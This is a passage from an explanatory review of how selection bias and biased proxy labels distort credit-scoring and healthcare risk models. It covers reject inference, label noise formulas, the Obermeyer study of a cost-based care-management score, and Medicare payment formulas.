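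Leaving declined applicants out is also risky. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, tested this industry practice on a nationally representative sample of bureau records. They found that it made little difference to how well a score ranked people but significantly affected the accuracy of its forecasts. The practice may therefore be acceptable for a lender that only needs to rank applicants by risk, but not for one that sets interest rates from predicted default probabilities.

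The best test of reject inference uses loans granted at random, which hardly any researchers have had. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used such loans from a company that makes very small loans. They concluded that guessing labels for declined applicants has only "modest potential" to improve a model, and that testing such methods on previously approved customers gives misleading results. Correcting the evaluation helped more. Profit rose by about 8% when they chose how many people to approve using a performance estimate that accounted for declined applicants. Only the random loans produced true outcomes for people the lender would normally refuse.

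### Thin files and noisier scores

Having a file at the credit bureau is not enough if the file contains little information. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied whether American credit scores predict default equally well for everyone. They linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymised people to property records and to a data broker's marketing file, which they used to estimate who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority.

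Blattner and Nelson used the bureau form of reject inference because many of the mortgage applicants in their data had been turned down. They checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the following two years. This works unusually well for mortgages, because more than 90% of applicants already had some other form of credit. It would work much worse for people seeking their first loan.

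The score's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people by risk, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. The scoring model might fit these groups badly, for instance because it learned mostly from white and better-off borrowers or because the law forbids it to use race, or the credit reports might contain less information about them. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from 219 items in the reports, trained separate ones for each group, and tried giving the smaller groups more weight. None of this narrowed the gap much. Differences in the reports' contents, such as how often they showed few loans, a short history or an earlier default, accounted for about half of the gap. Blattner and Nelson attribute the rest partly to differences in how lenders report defaults and partly to default being harder to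 predict in some groups.

A lender with a noisy score refuses some applicants who would have repaid. Those people then build up no record of repayment, so their files stay thin. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would close about half the gap in mortgage approvals. That figure comes from an economic model with some strong simplifications (it leaves out interest rates, for example), so the accuracy gap is better established than its effect on approvals.

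Later work has found that the same kind of score can also understate differences between groups in recorded delinquency. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked bureau records to census and tax files for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on some debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white and 39% of Asian people. Similarly, Coots and colleagues' reconstruction of their lending platform's model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

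These findings are compatible with Blattner and Nelson's, because a score can rank the members of a group poorly and also be too optimistic about the group on average. Blattner and Nelson saw unequal default rates at equal scores in their data, and showed by simulation that noise alone could produce this pattern when the groups' underlying default rates differ. Bakker and colleagues cite a later version of that paper as finding no such bias among mortgage applicants, who are more creditworthy than the population as a whole.

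Outside data on race can hide the problem. The company behind the score had reported no racial bias, using the racial make-up of people's ZIP codes in place of their own race. Bakker and colleagues repeated that analysis, also found no bias, and traced this mainly to the ZIP codes. When they used the race that people had reported to the census, the gap appeared.

### Definitions, delay and checking

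A credit bureau defines default to suit its customers in general, so its definition may differ from a particular lender's. The score that Bakker and colleagues studied predicts whether a person will fall 90 days behind on any account within two years. The French lender in Nguyen's study counted a customer as bad after 30 days, within one year. Someone who pays 45 days late has defaulted by the lender's definition but not by the score's.

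"Any account" also covers many kinds of debt. Bakker and colleagues found that the most common source of serious delinquency among young adults was unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills that had gone to debt collectors, followed by medical bills. Credit cards, car loans, student loans and mortgages accounted for far less. A mortgage lender that buys data on this outcome is partly predicting who will have a dispute with a phone company or an expensive illness. Blattner and Nelson could choose a stricter definition, but that involves a tradeoff. Counting every missed card payment would catch the most future mortgage defaulters but also flag many people who go on to pay their mortgages. Requiring a longer delay reduces these false alarms but misses more of the defaulters.

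Employment and tax records have the same weakness. Bakker and colleagues set income to zero for anyone who filed no tax return and had no wages reported by an employer, so someone who lived on unreported cash wages would be recorded the same way as someone with no income.

The records also arrive late. *Understanding the role of age and U.S. acculturation factors*, a study of cancer deaths among Hispanic Americans published in April 2026, used public links to the national death index that stopped at the end of 2019. A developer who trained a model on those links in 2026 would have no data on deaths from the COVID-19 pandemic.

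Finally, the buyer can seldom check the linkage. To protect privacy, the organisation that links the files usually removes names and addresses before releasing them, and *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error* notes that researchers must then rely on that organisation's account of the linkage quality. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues could test the hospital rules only because the intensive care registry had kept the identifiers. Nobody had tested those rules before, although researchers used the data widely.

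Comparing two sources of data can show that they disagree without showing which is right. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* compared the deaths recorded by two American health systems with the Social Security Administration's death file. It found significant discrepancies and had no authoritative source to show which record was correct. Checking a matching method against known deaths can also understate how many deaths it misses. *Optimizing the Retrieval of the Vital Status of Cancer Patients*, a French study, estimated how many deaths its matching missed by testing it on patients whom the hospital already knew to be dead. The estimate was a third of what the researchers expected, probably because most of those patients had died in hospital, where staff had filled in the death certificate from the same records, making these deaths easier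 to match.

### Files that nobody can join

Sometimes the law or the data supplier forbids linking individuals' records, but both sides can publish totals, which can still narrow the range of possible outcomes. Suppose a lender declined 500 of 1,000 applicants, and a credit bureau reports that 100 of the 1,000 defaulted on some debt but will not name them. The declined group could include none of the defaulters, all 100, or any number in between, so its default rate is between 0% and 20%.

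Now suppose both files give totals by district. In the first district, the lender declined 450 of 500 applicants, and 90 of the 500 defaulted. It approved only 50 people there, so it must have declined at least 40 of the 90 defaulters. In the second district, it declined 50 of 500 applicants, and 10 of the 500 defaulted, so it declined between 0 and 10 defaulters. The 500 declined applicants across both districts therefore include between 40 and 100 defaulters, a rate of 8% to 20%.

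*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning when race or sex is missing instead of the outcome. In its example, a bank knows applicants' savings and occupations, and a census shows how occupation relates to ethnicity. The method generates many combined populations that fit both datasets and calculates the difference between two groups' approval rates in each. In 25,000 simulated cases, the true difference always fell within the resulting range, but the range averaged 57 percentage points wide. A bank might learn only that minority applicants were somewhere between 20 points less likely and 37 points more likely to get a loan.

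A wide range can be enough if all of it lies on one side of a threshold. On a standard dataset about income, women's rate of favourable predictions was below 80% of men's across the whole range, and 80% is the level below which American employment regulators begin to suspect discrimination. The method has so far handled only three yes-or-no variables at a time, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

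### A linkage that worked

Bakker and colleagues got further than most because the US Census Bureau, where two of them work, already held the census and tax files and could lawfully join them. The Census Bureau and the credit bureau could link their records by Social Security number, using a procedure that scrambled the identities. They also agreed in advance on the list of Social Security numbers that defined the sample, so if a person on the list had no match, it was because that person had no credit file, not because the matching had failed. Most projects that link to a death registry cannot tell a missing record from a failed match.

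The linkage still missed people who could not be identified in the census. In an earlier evaluation, 92% of census records for white people could be given a linking key, compared with 88% for Black people and 80% for Hispanic people. Bakker and colleagues judge these differences too small to change their estimate of how many people have a credit file. Their data also came from snapshots taken every four years, the last in June 2020. Because the files are anonymous and confidential, a lender cannot use them to look up what happened to the people it declined.

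## How does past unequal treatment get into a label?

When a death registry misses some of a group's deaths, the group's recorded mortality falls below the true figure. Discrimination can distort a label in the same way, by changing how many of a group's true cases anyone records. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, put this into a formula. They were studying rearrest as a substitute for reoffending, but the formula fits any yes-or-no label:

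P(Y = 1 | x, a) = (1 − γ(x, a)) · P(Y* = 1 | x, a)

Here x is a person's features and a is the person's group. P(Y* = 1 | x, a) is the share of people with those features in that group who truly have the outcome. The records miss a share γ(x, a) of those cases, so 1 − γ is the recording rate. The formula assumes that the records contain no false cases, such as arrests of innocent people. Fogliato and colleagues concede that this assumption is implausible but make it to keep the algebra short.

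### One score, two levels of risk

Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups need extra care, and the records capture 90% of the cases in Group 1 but only 60% in Group 2. The label marks 27% of Group 1 (0.9 × 0.30) and 18% of Group 2 (0.6 × 0.30) as needing extra care. Group 2 appears to need a third less care, even though the two groups are equally ill.

Suppose a model predicts this label with perfect calibration and gives one person from each group a score of 0.18. Dividing by the recording rate gives their true risks, which are 0.20 for the member of Group 1 (0.18 / 0.9) and 0.30 for the member of Group 2 (0.18 / 0.6). At any given score, a member of Group 2 is 1.5 times as likely to need care as a member of Group 1. Scores in Group 2 also can't exceed 0.60, because someone in that group who is certain to need care has only a 60% chance of being recorded as needing it. A hospital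 that offered care only to people scoring above 0.65 would therefore take nobody from Group 2.

An auditor with only the records would find nothing wrong with the calibration. Fogliato and colleagues make the same point about courts, where a tool can look fair as a predictor of rearrest and still predict reoffending unfairly.

Collecting ten times as many records would make the 27% and the 18% more precise but would not move either towards 30%. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two engineers. One finds that her smile detector often misses women's smiles, and she fixes this by adding more pictures of women. Her colleague's model seldom rates women as suitable job candidates, so he also collects more records of women, but nothing changes because his labels are ratings that people gave the candidates, and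 the new records contain the same kind of ratings.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments consistent with this account. The researchers took standard datasets, treated the original labels as correct, and damaged the training data in different ways. Changing some of the disadvantaged group's labels affected fairness far more than removing the group from training altogether, which usually made little difference. On a dataset about income, the model was originally 8 percentage points worse at identifying high-earning women than high-earning men. After the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, the gap was 21 points. In six of eight comparisons with this much label damage, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a slightly smaller gap than including it, although most of these differences could be due to chance.

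Higher accuracy doesn't help either, because accuracy measured on biased labels is biased too, as *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) points out. In the example above, a model that correctly gave everyone a 30% risk would seem to overstate Group 2's need by two-thirds, and a developer would probably prefer one that predicted 18% for that group.

Giving a model more information can worsen its predictions of the true outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, its resident has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes to be arrested that many times there. But the same person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood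 to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

### Four routes into the label

Past unequal treatment can make a label differ between groups because the groups had unequal access, scrutiny, or judgement, or because the treatment caused a real difference in outcomes that the label records accurately.

Unequal access keeps events out of the records, as when sick people cannot afford a doctor. Patients who reach a clinic may still not get the right diagnosis. Suresh and Guttag cite evidence that women are more likely than men to be undiagnosed or misdiagnosed when a condition's symptoms include self-reported pain. In the formula, γ is higher for the group that gets less care.

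When one group is watched more closely than others, more of what it does ends up in the records. A factory that watches one group of workers more closely will find more of that group's mistakes. Managers may then take the higher count as a reason to watch the group even more closely, as police may do with arrests. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in banks. Fraud analysts cannot inspect every transaction, so most of the fraud they know about is the kind they already suspected.

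People under close watch also attract more false records, which the simple formula leaves out. Let φ be the share of people without the outcome whom the records wrongly show as having it. Then, for people with given features in a given group,

P(Y = 1) = (1 − γ) · P(Y* = 1) + φ · (1 − P(Y* = 1))

Suppose 10% of the people in each of two groups commit an offence. In the heavily patrolled group, police arrest 80% of offenders and 3% of innocent people. In the other group, they arrest 40% and 0.5%. If arrest is used as the label for offending, the measured offending rates are 10.7% and about 4.5%. About a quarter of the people arrested in the first group are innocent, and its measured rate is close to the true one only because the number of innocent people arrested is close to the number of offenders missed.

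Unequal judgement changes the label after someone has observed the person, as when a manager gives the same work a lower mark because a woman did it. Fawkes and colleagues cite evidence that performance reviews are too low for some groups and also track the quality of their work less closely. Favouritism has a similar effect. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) models assessors who pass a share β of the unqualified members of an advantaged group, so that

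recorded rate = (1 − β) · true rate + β

If 30% of the group is qualified and β is 0.1, 37% will be recorded as qualified. Another group with the same true rate will look seven percentage points less qualified, although nobody marked its members down.

A label can accurately record a difference that injustice produced. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) use loans to distinguish this from an inaccurate label. If loan officers reject applicants because of their ethnicity, and a developer uses those rejections as labels, the labels misstate who could have repaid. But if discrimination by employers has left a group with lower incomes, its members may default more often, and labels that record those defaults are accurate. Suresh and Guttag call this second case "historical bias".

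Historical bias differs from measurement error because the label matches the true outcome. In the formula, γ is zero for both groups, but P(Y* = 1) differs between them. Better measurement therefore cannot remove the difference. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) notes that historical bias can occur even in a highly accurate and reliable system.

A label can contain several of these biases at once, and one can hide another. Suppose bad housing and polluted air raise the true need for care to 40% in Group 2, compared with 30% in Group 1, while the recording rates stay at 60% for Group 2 and 90% for Group 1. The label then shows need in 24% of Group 2 and 27% of Group 1, so Group 2 looks healthier even though injustice has made it sicker. A developer who equalised these two rates would still give Group 2 too little care.

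### Should anyone correct an accurate label?

Weerts and colleagues point out that data alone cannot show whether a group difference in a label is a measurement error or a real inequality. If records show a need for care in 27% of one group and 18% of another, true need could be 30% in both, with 90% of cases recorded in the first group and 60% in the second. True need could also be 30% and 20%, with 90% of cases recorded in both groups. A developer needs outside evidence, such as research on access to care, to choose between these explanations.

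Without such evidence, people fall back on assumptions. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) describes one, "what you see is what you get", which holds that the recorded data closely match the truth. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) contrasts it with "we're all equal", which holds that the groups do not differ in their true outcomes, so any gap between their labels must come from the recording. The first assumption is wrong when recording is unequal, and the second is wrong when injustice has made the true outcomes unequal. A lender who relied on the second could make loans that people with unfairly low incomes cannot repay.

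According to Weerts and colleagues, correcting a mismeasured label serves formal equality, the principle of treating like people alike, while adjusting for real inequality serves substantive equality, which takes account of people's unequal starting points. They argue that under European Union law, correcting the label should count as avoiding discrimination, but adjusting for real inequality may count as "positive action", which the EU's Court of Justice permits only within narrow limits. For example, the court ruled against an employer that had automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man.

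The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that using accurate evidence can still be unjust. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* reports a talk in which she distinguished injustices that make a prediction less accurate from those that do not. In one of her examples, an insurer correctly finds that women who have suffered domestic violence have higher medical costs, and charges one of them more. The insurer has then used a wrong done to her as a reason to make her worse off, which Hellman calls "compounding injustice".

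In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), Eidelson doubts that such a decision wrongs the individual in the way Hellman believes. He worries more that predictions help keep whole groups at a disadvantage. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), the injustice of the original condition is central to Hellman's argument, while Eidelson finds a severe enough pattern of inequality worrying in itself.

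Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, think that Hellman's principle is too broad. They compare a system that forecasts crime from an area's past crime records with one that uses evenly spaced cameras to find crimes in progress. Both send police mainly to minority neighbourhoods, where mistakes harm innocent residents, so both compound injustice. Yet the forecasts seem less fair. Loi and colleagues propose asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. Camera footage would still be informative, but past crime figures would be much less so if segregation and disinvestment concentrated crime in those areas.

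Loi and colleagues would be more cautious about using evidence that fails this test to punish people or restrict their liberty, but they see the failure as an extra reason to use the evidence to help. For example, unstable housing may predict that a treatment will go badly because patients miss appointments or cannot store the medicine. They would then offer transport or help with housing rather than withhold the treatment. Diabetes that makes a drug less effective passes the test, even if poverty contributed to the diabetes, because the drug would work no better for a diabetic patient in a just world.

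The test requires a guess about a world nobody has observed. Loi and colleagues accept this and ask only for reasonable confidence. That seems attainable for camera footage but harder for something like a criminal record, because people disagree about why past offences predict future ones. Their distinction between helping and punishing is more useful in practice, because a developer can often find out what a score will be used for even when people dispute the reasons for a group difference.

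*Bias In, Bias Out* is more pessimistic about technical fixes. It argues that racial inequality in risk assessment comes from prediction itself, because every prediction uses the past to guess the future.

### Why deleting the group column does not help

Developers often try to prevent discrimination by removing race or sex from the data. A model without the group column predicts an average of the groups' labels:

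E[Y | x] = Σₐ P(a | x) · E[Y | x, a]

For a yes-or-no label, E[Y | x] is the probability that the label is 1 for a person with features x, and P(a | x) is the probability that this person belongs to group a. The better x predicts the group, the closer E[Y | x] comes to that group's own biased label.

The table returns to the two equally ill groups with recorded rates of 27% and 18%, and assumes that they are the same size.

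| How often the features point to the right group | Score if they suggest Group 1 | Score if they suggest Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 80% | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| 90% | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| 100% | 27.0% | 18.0% |

Deleting the column closes the gap only when the other features contain no information about the group, and even then every score is below the true 30%.

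The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* show the same pattern. The researchers relabelled every positive case in the disadvantaged group as negative, trained models without the group column, and tested them on the original labels. The result was clearest for chest X-rays, where a model could tell men's images from women's almost perfectly. The gap between the sexes in the share of disease the model detected grew from 1 percentage point to 48. In the COMPAS data, where the other features are a much weaker guide to race, the gap did not change significantly. When the features are a weak guide to group membership, the false labels lower scores in both groups.

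A developer can also delete the revealing features, which reduced the effect of the false labels in the same experiments. But Weerts and colleagues warn that a model can often recover the association from subtler combinations of features, and that the deleted features may be useful for legitimate predictions.

Sometimes the recording rate depends only on a trait that is more common in one group, such as having health insurance. Suppose the records capture 90% of cases among people with insurance and 40% among those without. If everyone in Group 1 has insurance but only 40% of Group 2 does, the groups' recording rates are again 90% and 60%. The group column adds nothing to a model that includes insurance status, so deleting that column leaves every score unchanged.

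Deleting the column can also make the bias harder to correct, because the correction requires knowing who belongs to which group. An analyst who has that information and knows each group's recording rate can divide 27% by 0.9 and 18% by 0.6 to recover the true rate of 30% for both. Group data can be useful even when labels are accurate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that a feature may predict the outcome differently in different groups. Fitting a separate model for each group can then correct the errors of a single model.

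### Random errors that affect both groups equally

Random errors that are equally common in every group do not make equally ill groups look different. Suresh and Guttag say that, given enough data, a model trained on labels with purely random errors will learn what it would have learned from correct ones. This does not hold for yes-or-no labels. The clerk's random mistakes, for example, made a rare condition look common.

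Suppose clerks reverse 10% of the labels at random in two groups of equal size. If 30% of each group truly need care, the recorded rate is 34% in both. But if 40% of one group and 20% of the other need care, the recorded rates are 42% and 26%. The first group needs twice as much care but appears to need only 1.6 times as much. A hospital that divided its budget according to recorded need would give the sicker group 62% of the money when its fair share was 67%.

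Random error also makes data less informative. Reversing one label in ten shrinks every difference to 80% of its true size, so an analyst needs roughly 1.6 times as many cases (1 / 0.8²) to measure it as precisely. A developer may have enough extra records for a large group but not for a minority, and the model will then be less reliable for the minority even though the clerks made mistakes at the same rate for everyone.

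## What happened when health spending stood in for health need?

The best-documented case of a biased proxy label is a commercial risk score that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems want to enrol the patients who would benefit most. They cannot observe that benefit in advance, so they assume that the patients with the greatest need for care will benefit most. Need is not in the data either, so the score's developer used future medical spending in its place.

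In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested how well spending represents need in one commercial score. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply scores of this type to about 200 million Americans a year, and KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) puts the figure for this product alone at 100 million. Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial score, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its predictions, its label and the patients' later health records. Their data, from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Many patients appeared in more than one year, so the data included about 100,000 patient-years (one patient in one calendar year).

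The score used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year. It did not use race. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it sent background information to the patient's primary care doctor, who was asked to consider the programme.

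### Equal costs, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. These counts include only conditions that doctors had diagnosed, so Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at laboratory tests and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier research, the gap in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

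The score nevertheless predicted its label, cost, about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. Among the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found the score well calibrated across groups.

Both results are possible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Average yearly spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 lower when the particular conditions were also the same. Before accounting for illness, average spending was 12% higher for Black patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but they had 58% more active conditions (1.90 against 1.20).

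The two groups also received different kinds of care. Black patients made nearly twice as many emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits. At equal health, they had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency care and dialysis.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting to appointments or taking time away from jobs and children. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The spending data cannot show how much each cause contributed. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate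 Black patients' need.

### Where the 46.5% comes from

Of the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated what that share would be if Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. The researchers repeated this until the next pair were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

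This is the study's best-known figure, but it does not show what a better model would do, because the simulation used conditions that patients developed later, which no model could have known. It also replaced White patients only with sicker Black patients, not with sicker White ones. Judging by the sample sizes, the swaps would raise the share of Black patient-years above the threshold from about 4.5% to 12% and lower the White share from 2.8% to 1.8%. Finding out what a real model could achieve required training one on a different label.

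### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same features, again without race, and differed only in their label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

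| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. (The first figure differs from the commercial score's 17.7% because the researchers built their own cost model from this hospital's data.)

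The patients chosen by the conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all spending, about a quarter less than those chosen by the cost model. A health system that wanted only to find its most expensive patients would therefore prefer the cost model. But the two models were almost equally good at finding people with high avoidable costs (18.2% and 18.7%), the costs that care management is best able to reduce.

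Avoidable cost was also a much less biased label than total cost, although both come from the same bills. Black patients' heavier use of emergency care probably explains part of the difference. So a developer who has only billing data may still be able to choose a better label.

### How little the doctors' decisions corrected

A risk score need not determine who gets into a programme, because doctors who know their patients could notice that someone is sicker than the score indicates and enrol that person anyway. The health system had plenty of room for such decisions, since it enrolled patients in only 1.3% of patient-years, less than half the share that scored above the automatic threshold.

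Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the health system had enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score but picked them at random, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had instead picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the share would have been 26.9%. Ignoring the commercial score and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health overall would have raised it to 29.2%.

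The people who enrolled were no sicker overall than a randomly chosen group would have been. They had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% for the random group and 7.6% for the patients with the worst predicted health.

These comparisons do not isolate the doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had continuous insurance. Doctors may also have favoured people who seemed likely to take part. But together, the decisions made after the score did very little to correct its bias.

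### The manufacturer's response

Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product and contacted its manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. Press reports, including PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum.

The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the features and training method but changed the label to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84% by the paper's counts, though a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked at the time, gives 86%.

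Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company said that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information meant to guide selection, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. The enrolment figures are strong evidence against that defence for the health system in the study, but other health systems may give their doctors more information or more time to use it.

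New York's financial services and health regulators wrote that the results were unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not", according to FOX 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They called for proof that Impact Pro did not discriminate, or an end to its use.

How commercial scores have changed since then is much less clear. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues were working with the manufacturer, without pay, and hoped to include a better label in a future version, but this does not establish that hospitals ever received the new score. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) still calls predicting medical expenses "a common strategy" for choosing care-management patients, but it cites the 2019 study for this, so it is weak evidence about current practice.

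Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the largest health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. The society had published a comparison of the ten most widely used scores in 2016, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Was cost a reasonable choice?

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health spending was a defensible proxy for health need. Sicker people usually cost more, insurers already have detailed records of what everyone costs, and no equally simple measure of health exists. Care management is also partly meant to reduce costs. According to Government Technology, the patients in the study came under contracts that make hospitals and doctors bear some of the financial risk of the care they provide, which gives a hospital good reason to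 look for patients who will be expensive.

The strength of this defence depends on whether the programmes can reduce the costs that the score predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that the programmes do not reduce spending overall. The programmes mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money therefore has more reason to predict avoidable cost than total cost.

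The alternative labels have weaknesses too. A count of chronic conditions counts mild and severe conditions equally and leaves out undiagnosed illnesses. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap in health at the 97th percentile is larger than the recorded one (4.8 conditions against 3.8), and a model trained on the counts would still underestimate Black patients' need.

The study also did not test whether the sickest patients benefit most from care management. Some may be too ill for better coordination to help, while patients with fewer conditions might avoid a hospital stay because a nurse phones them. Creating a label for benefit would require comparing how similar patients fared with and without the programme.

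Some of the findings apply more widely than others. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national sample, but the label experiment and the enrolment figures come from insured patients at one academic hospital. The main analysis compared only Black and White patients, and because of how it classified race, the researchers could not study people who belonged to more than one racial group.

### Medicare still pays by predicted spending

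Spending remains the official target in a much larger system, Medicare, the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) puts spending on these plans at more than $450 billion a year. The government pays an insurer a fixed sum for each member, based on a prediction of that person's spending from age, sex and diagnosed conditions. If it paid the same for everybody, insurers could profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones.

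Cost is a more natural target here than in care management, because the government is trying to pay insurers what their members' care will cost. But the payment formula is fitted to past spending in traditional Medicare, which pays for each service separately. If a group had trouble getting care, its past spending is lower than the cost of treating it properly. The true outcome could be defined as the cost of members' care under existing patterns or the cost of adequate care, but only the first appears in the records.

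*Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, the study behind the same researchers' policy brief, approximated the government's formula with data on 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare. Predicted spending exceeded actual spending by $691 a year for Black people, $1,088 for Hispanic people and $1,513 for Asian people and Pacific Islanders. It was too low by $129 for White people and $448 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

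The formula does not use race, so it predicts the same spending for people of the same age and sex with the same diagnoses in the same county. If Black patients with those diagnoses receive less care, their predicted spending will exceed their actual spending. Gaps like this may explain why the formula seems at first to favour most minority groups. An insurer could keep the difference as profit or use it to provide care that these members would otherwise have missed.

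A more accurate formula could remove that money. In *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026) built a model called Franklin from the same information the government uses. Franklin explained 44% of the variation in costs, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with 15% for the current formula. It also placed 15.8% of Black people in the tenth of members with the lowest predicted costs, up from 10.1% under the current formula. For Hispanic people, the share rose from 12.2% to 22.9%. Payments based on these predictions would probably give insurers less money for many people whose low spending partly reflects poor access to care.

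The case for accuracy is still strong. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, the current formula overestimates costs by 46% for people with none of the diagnoses it counts, or about $14.5 billion a year. They also cite an official estimate that Medicare overpaid private plans by $38 billion in 2024 because the plans attracted members who cost less than predicted. They say the effect on minority groups still needs to be determined before anyone adopts such a model.

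Reitsma and colleagues would instead decide how much extra to pay for each disadvantaged group and build that into the formula. To illustrate, they estimated what members of each group would have spent if they had used care the way White people of the same age, sex, county and number of diagnosed conditions did. The resulting extra payments ranged from $300 a year for American Indians and Alaska Natives to $604 for Asian people and Pacific Islanders, and were $518 for Black people.

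The formula could deliver these sums by paying more for conditions common in the disadvantaged groups, or by adding a flat amount for each person in those groups. Either way, its accuracy hardly changed. The original formula explained 12.7% of the variation in spending, and the adjusted versions explained 12.6% or 12.7%. But the higher payments go to insurers, and Reitsma and colleagues warn that other policies would be needed to make sure patients benefit. Their estimate also relies on diagnoses, so it is too low for any group whose illnesses doctors often miss.

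### Asking patients about their pain

Changing the label has also helped to explain a racial difference in knee pain. Black patients with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Radiologists usually grade the damage from 0 to 4 on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. The scale may leave out some physical causes of pain, though researchers have often attributed the racial difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

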